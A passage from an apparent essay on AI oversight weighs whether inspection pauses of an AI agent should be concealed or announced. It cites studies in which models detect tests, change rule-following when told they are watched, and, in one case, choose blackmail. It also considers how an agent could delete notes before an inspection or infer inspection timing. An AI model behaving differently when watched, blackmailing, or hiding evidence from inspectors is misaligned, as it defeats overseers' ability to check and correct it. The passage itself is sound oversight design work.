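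Nadeau, in *AI pulls back the curtain*, also finds the evidence mixed. One model suspected a test and refused a racist request, while Claude Opus 4 noticed that a scenario looked artificial and chose blackmail anyway. So an inspector can't assume that an agent is on its best behaviour during an inspection.

Most of these studies concern artificial scenarios, whereas an inspected agent in a working team is doing real work. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an early report from a research training programme, found that models took placeholder file names and simplified tools as signs of a test, and changing requirements as a sign of real use. A's work looks as real after a pause as it did before, though A might suspect that someone is watching it.

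An experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues is closer to that situation. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models' rule-following differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between the two conditions, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. These were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, choosing between two written options. Still, an effect this large is a good reason to worry about telling an agent when to expect an inspection.

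Concealment therefore matters most when the inspector wants to observe what A does next. It matters much less when the inspector uses the pause to read A's existing records, because A can't change them. Telling A about the inspection afterward won't affect those findings, though A may behave differently in future.

### Why an agent may need to know

Hiding a pause from A can make it worse at its job. If A doesn't know that 40 minutes have passed, it may rely on an outdated price or miss a deadline. TicToc showed that current models often overlook elapsed time, but even a better model couldn't use that information if it were hidden.

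Concealment also misleads A's colleagues. If a person warns A about a mistake during the pause and the inspector holds the message back, they will probably assume A has read it. Giving A a delayed view causes many such misunderstandings. The inspector may have good reasons to deceive A for an hour, but the two people on the team haven't agreed to have their messages held back or rewritten. They may also make decisions based on what they think A knows.

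Discovery of a concealed pause could do lasting damage to trust. Suppose the overseers explain 21 gaps as outages, but one was really an inspection. If A finds out that one explanation was false but not which, it has reason to doubt all 21. It may also doubt an urgent message from the overseers, such as a warning to stop using a leaked password. The human colleagues may lose trust as well, and unlike A, they don't need notes to remember the incident.

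Nobody seems to have measured how discovering a hidden pause affects the cooperation of current AI agents. The effect might be small for an agent that keeps no memory between sessions. But an overseer who expects to work with the same people and agents for years has a lot to lose by giving a false explanation, and usually gains only one inspection from it.

Telling A in advance is more useful than telling it afterward, but also riskier. With notice, A could finish a file and hand over its tasks before the pause. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions as an open problem, because the agent should prepare for them without resisting them. An agent with something to hide could use the same warning to delete its notes. Advance notice therefore suits maintenance better than an inspection for misconduct, unless the inspector has already saved a copy of the notes.

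### Announcing the pause but not the reason

One compromise is to tell A that it stopped and for how long, but not why. When A resumes, it might read: "Your work stopped at 14:05 and resumed at 14:45. Check for changes before continuing." A then knows the correct time, can review its backlog, and hasn't been told anything false. Its colleagues can see the same notice, so they know A hasn't read their latest messages and can reassign urgent work.

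The notice must follow every long gap, including outages, slow tools and routine pauses, because it would reveal inspections if it appeared only after them. The safest design is a program that writes the notice from the clock alone and has no access to the reason for the gap. The notice also keeps inspections from standing out for lack of an explanation. Error messages that give a specific cause would still let A rule out some gaps as inspections, so the notice should replace them where A doesn't need the details.

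The overseers should tell the whole team beforehand that some pauses are inspections and that they won't say which. They could also give the share of pauses that are inspections, such as one in twenty. A can check that figure only if the overseers later publish the number of inspections. A monthly total is better than a list of dates, because A could use the dates to look for a connection between its actions and the inspections.

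This arrangement still gives A a reason to be careful after every pause. If A were more careful for 20 steps after each pause, and pauses came every 50 steps, 40 per cent of its work would be affected. An inspector who wants to know how A normally behaves should therefore look at the steps before a pause or long after it. A might also be more careful all the time because it knows that inspections happen. That would help an overseer who mainly wants A to behave well, but it would also make it harder to find out what A would do if it believed nobody was checking.
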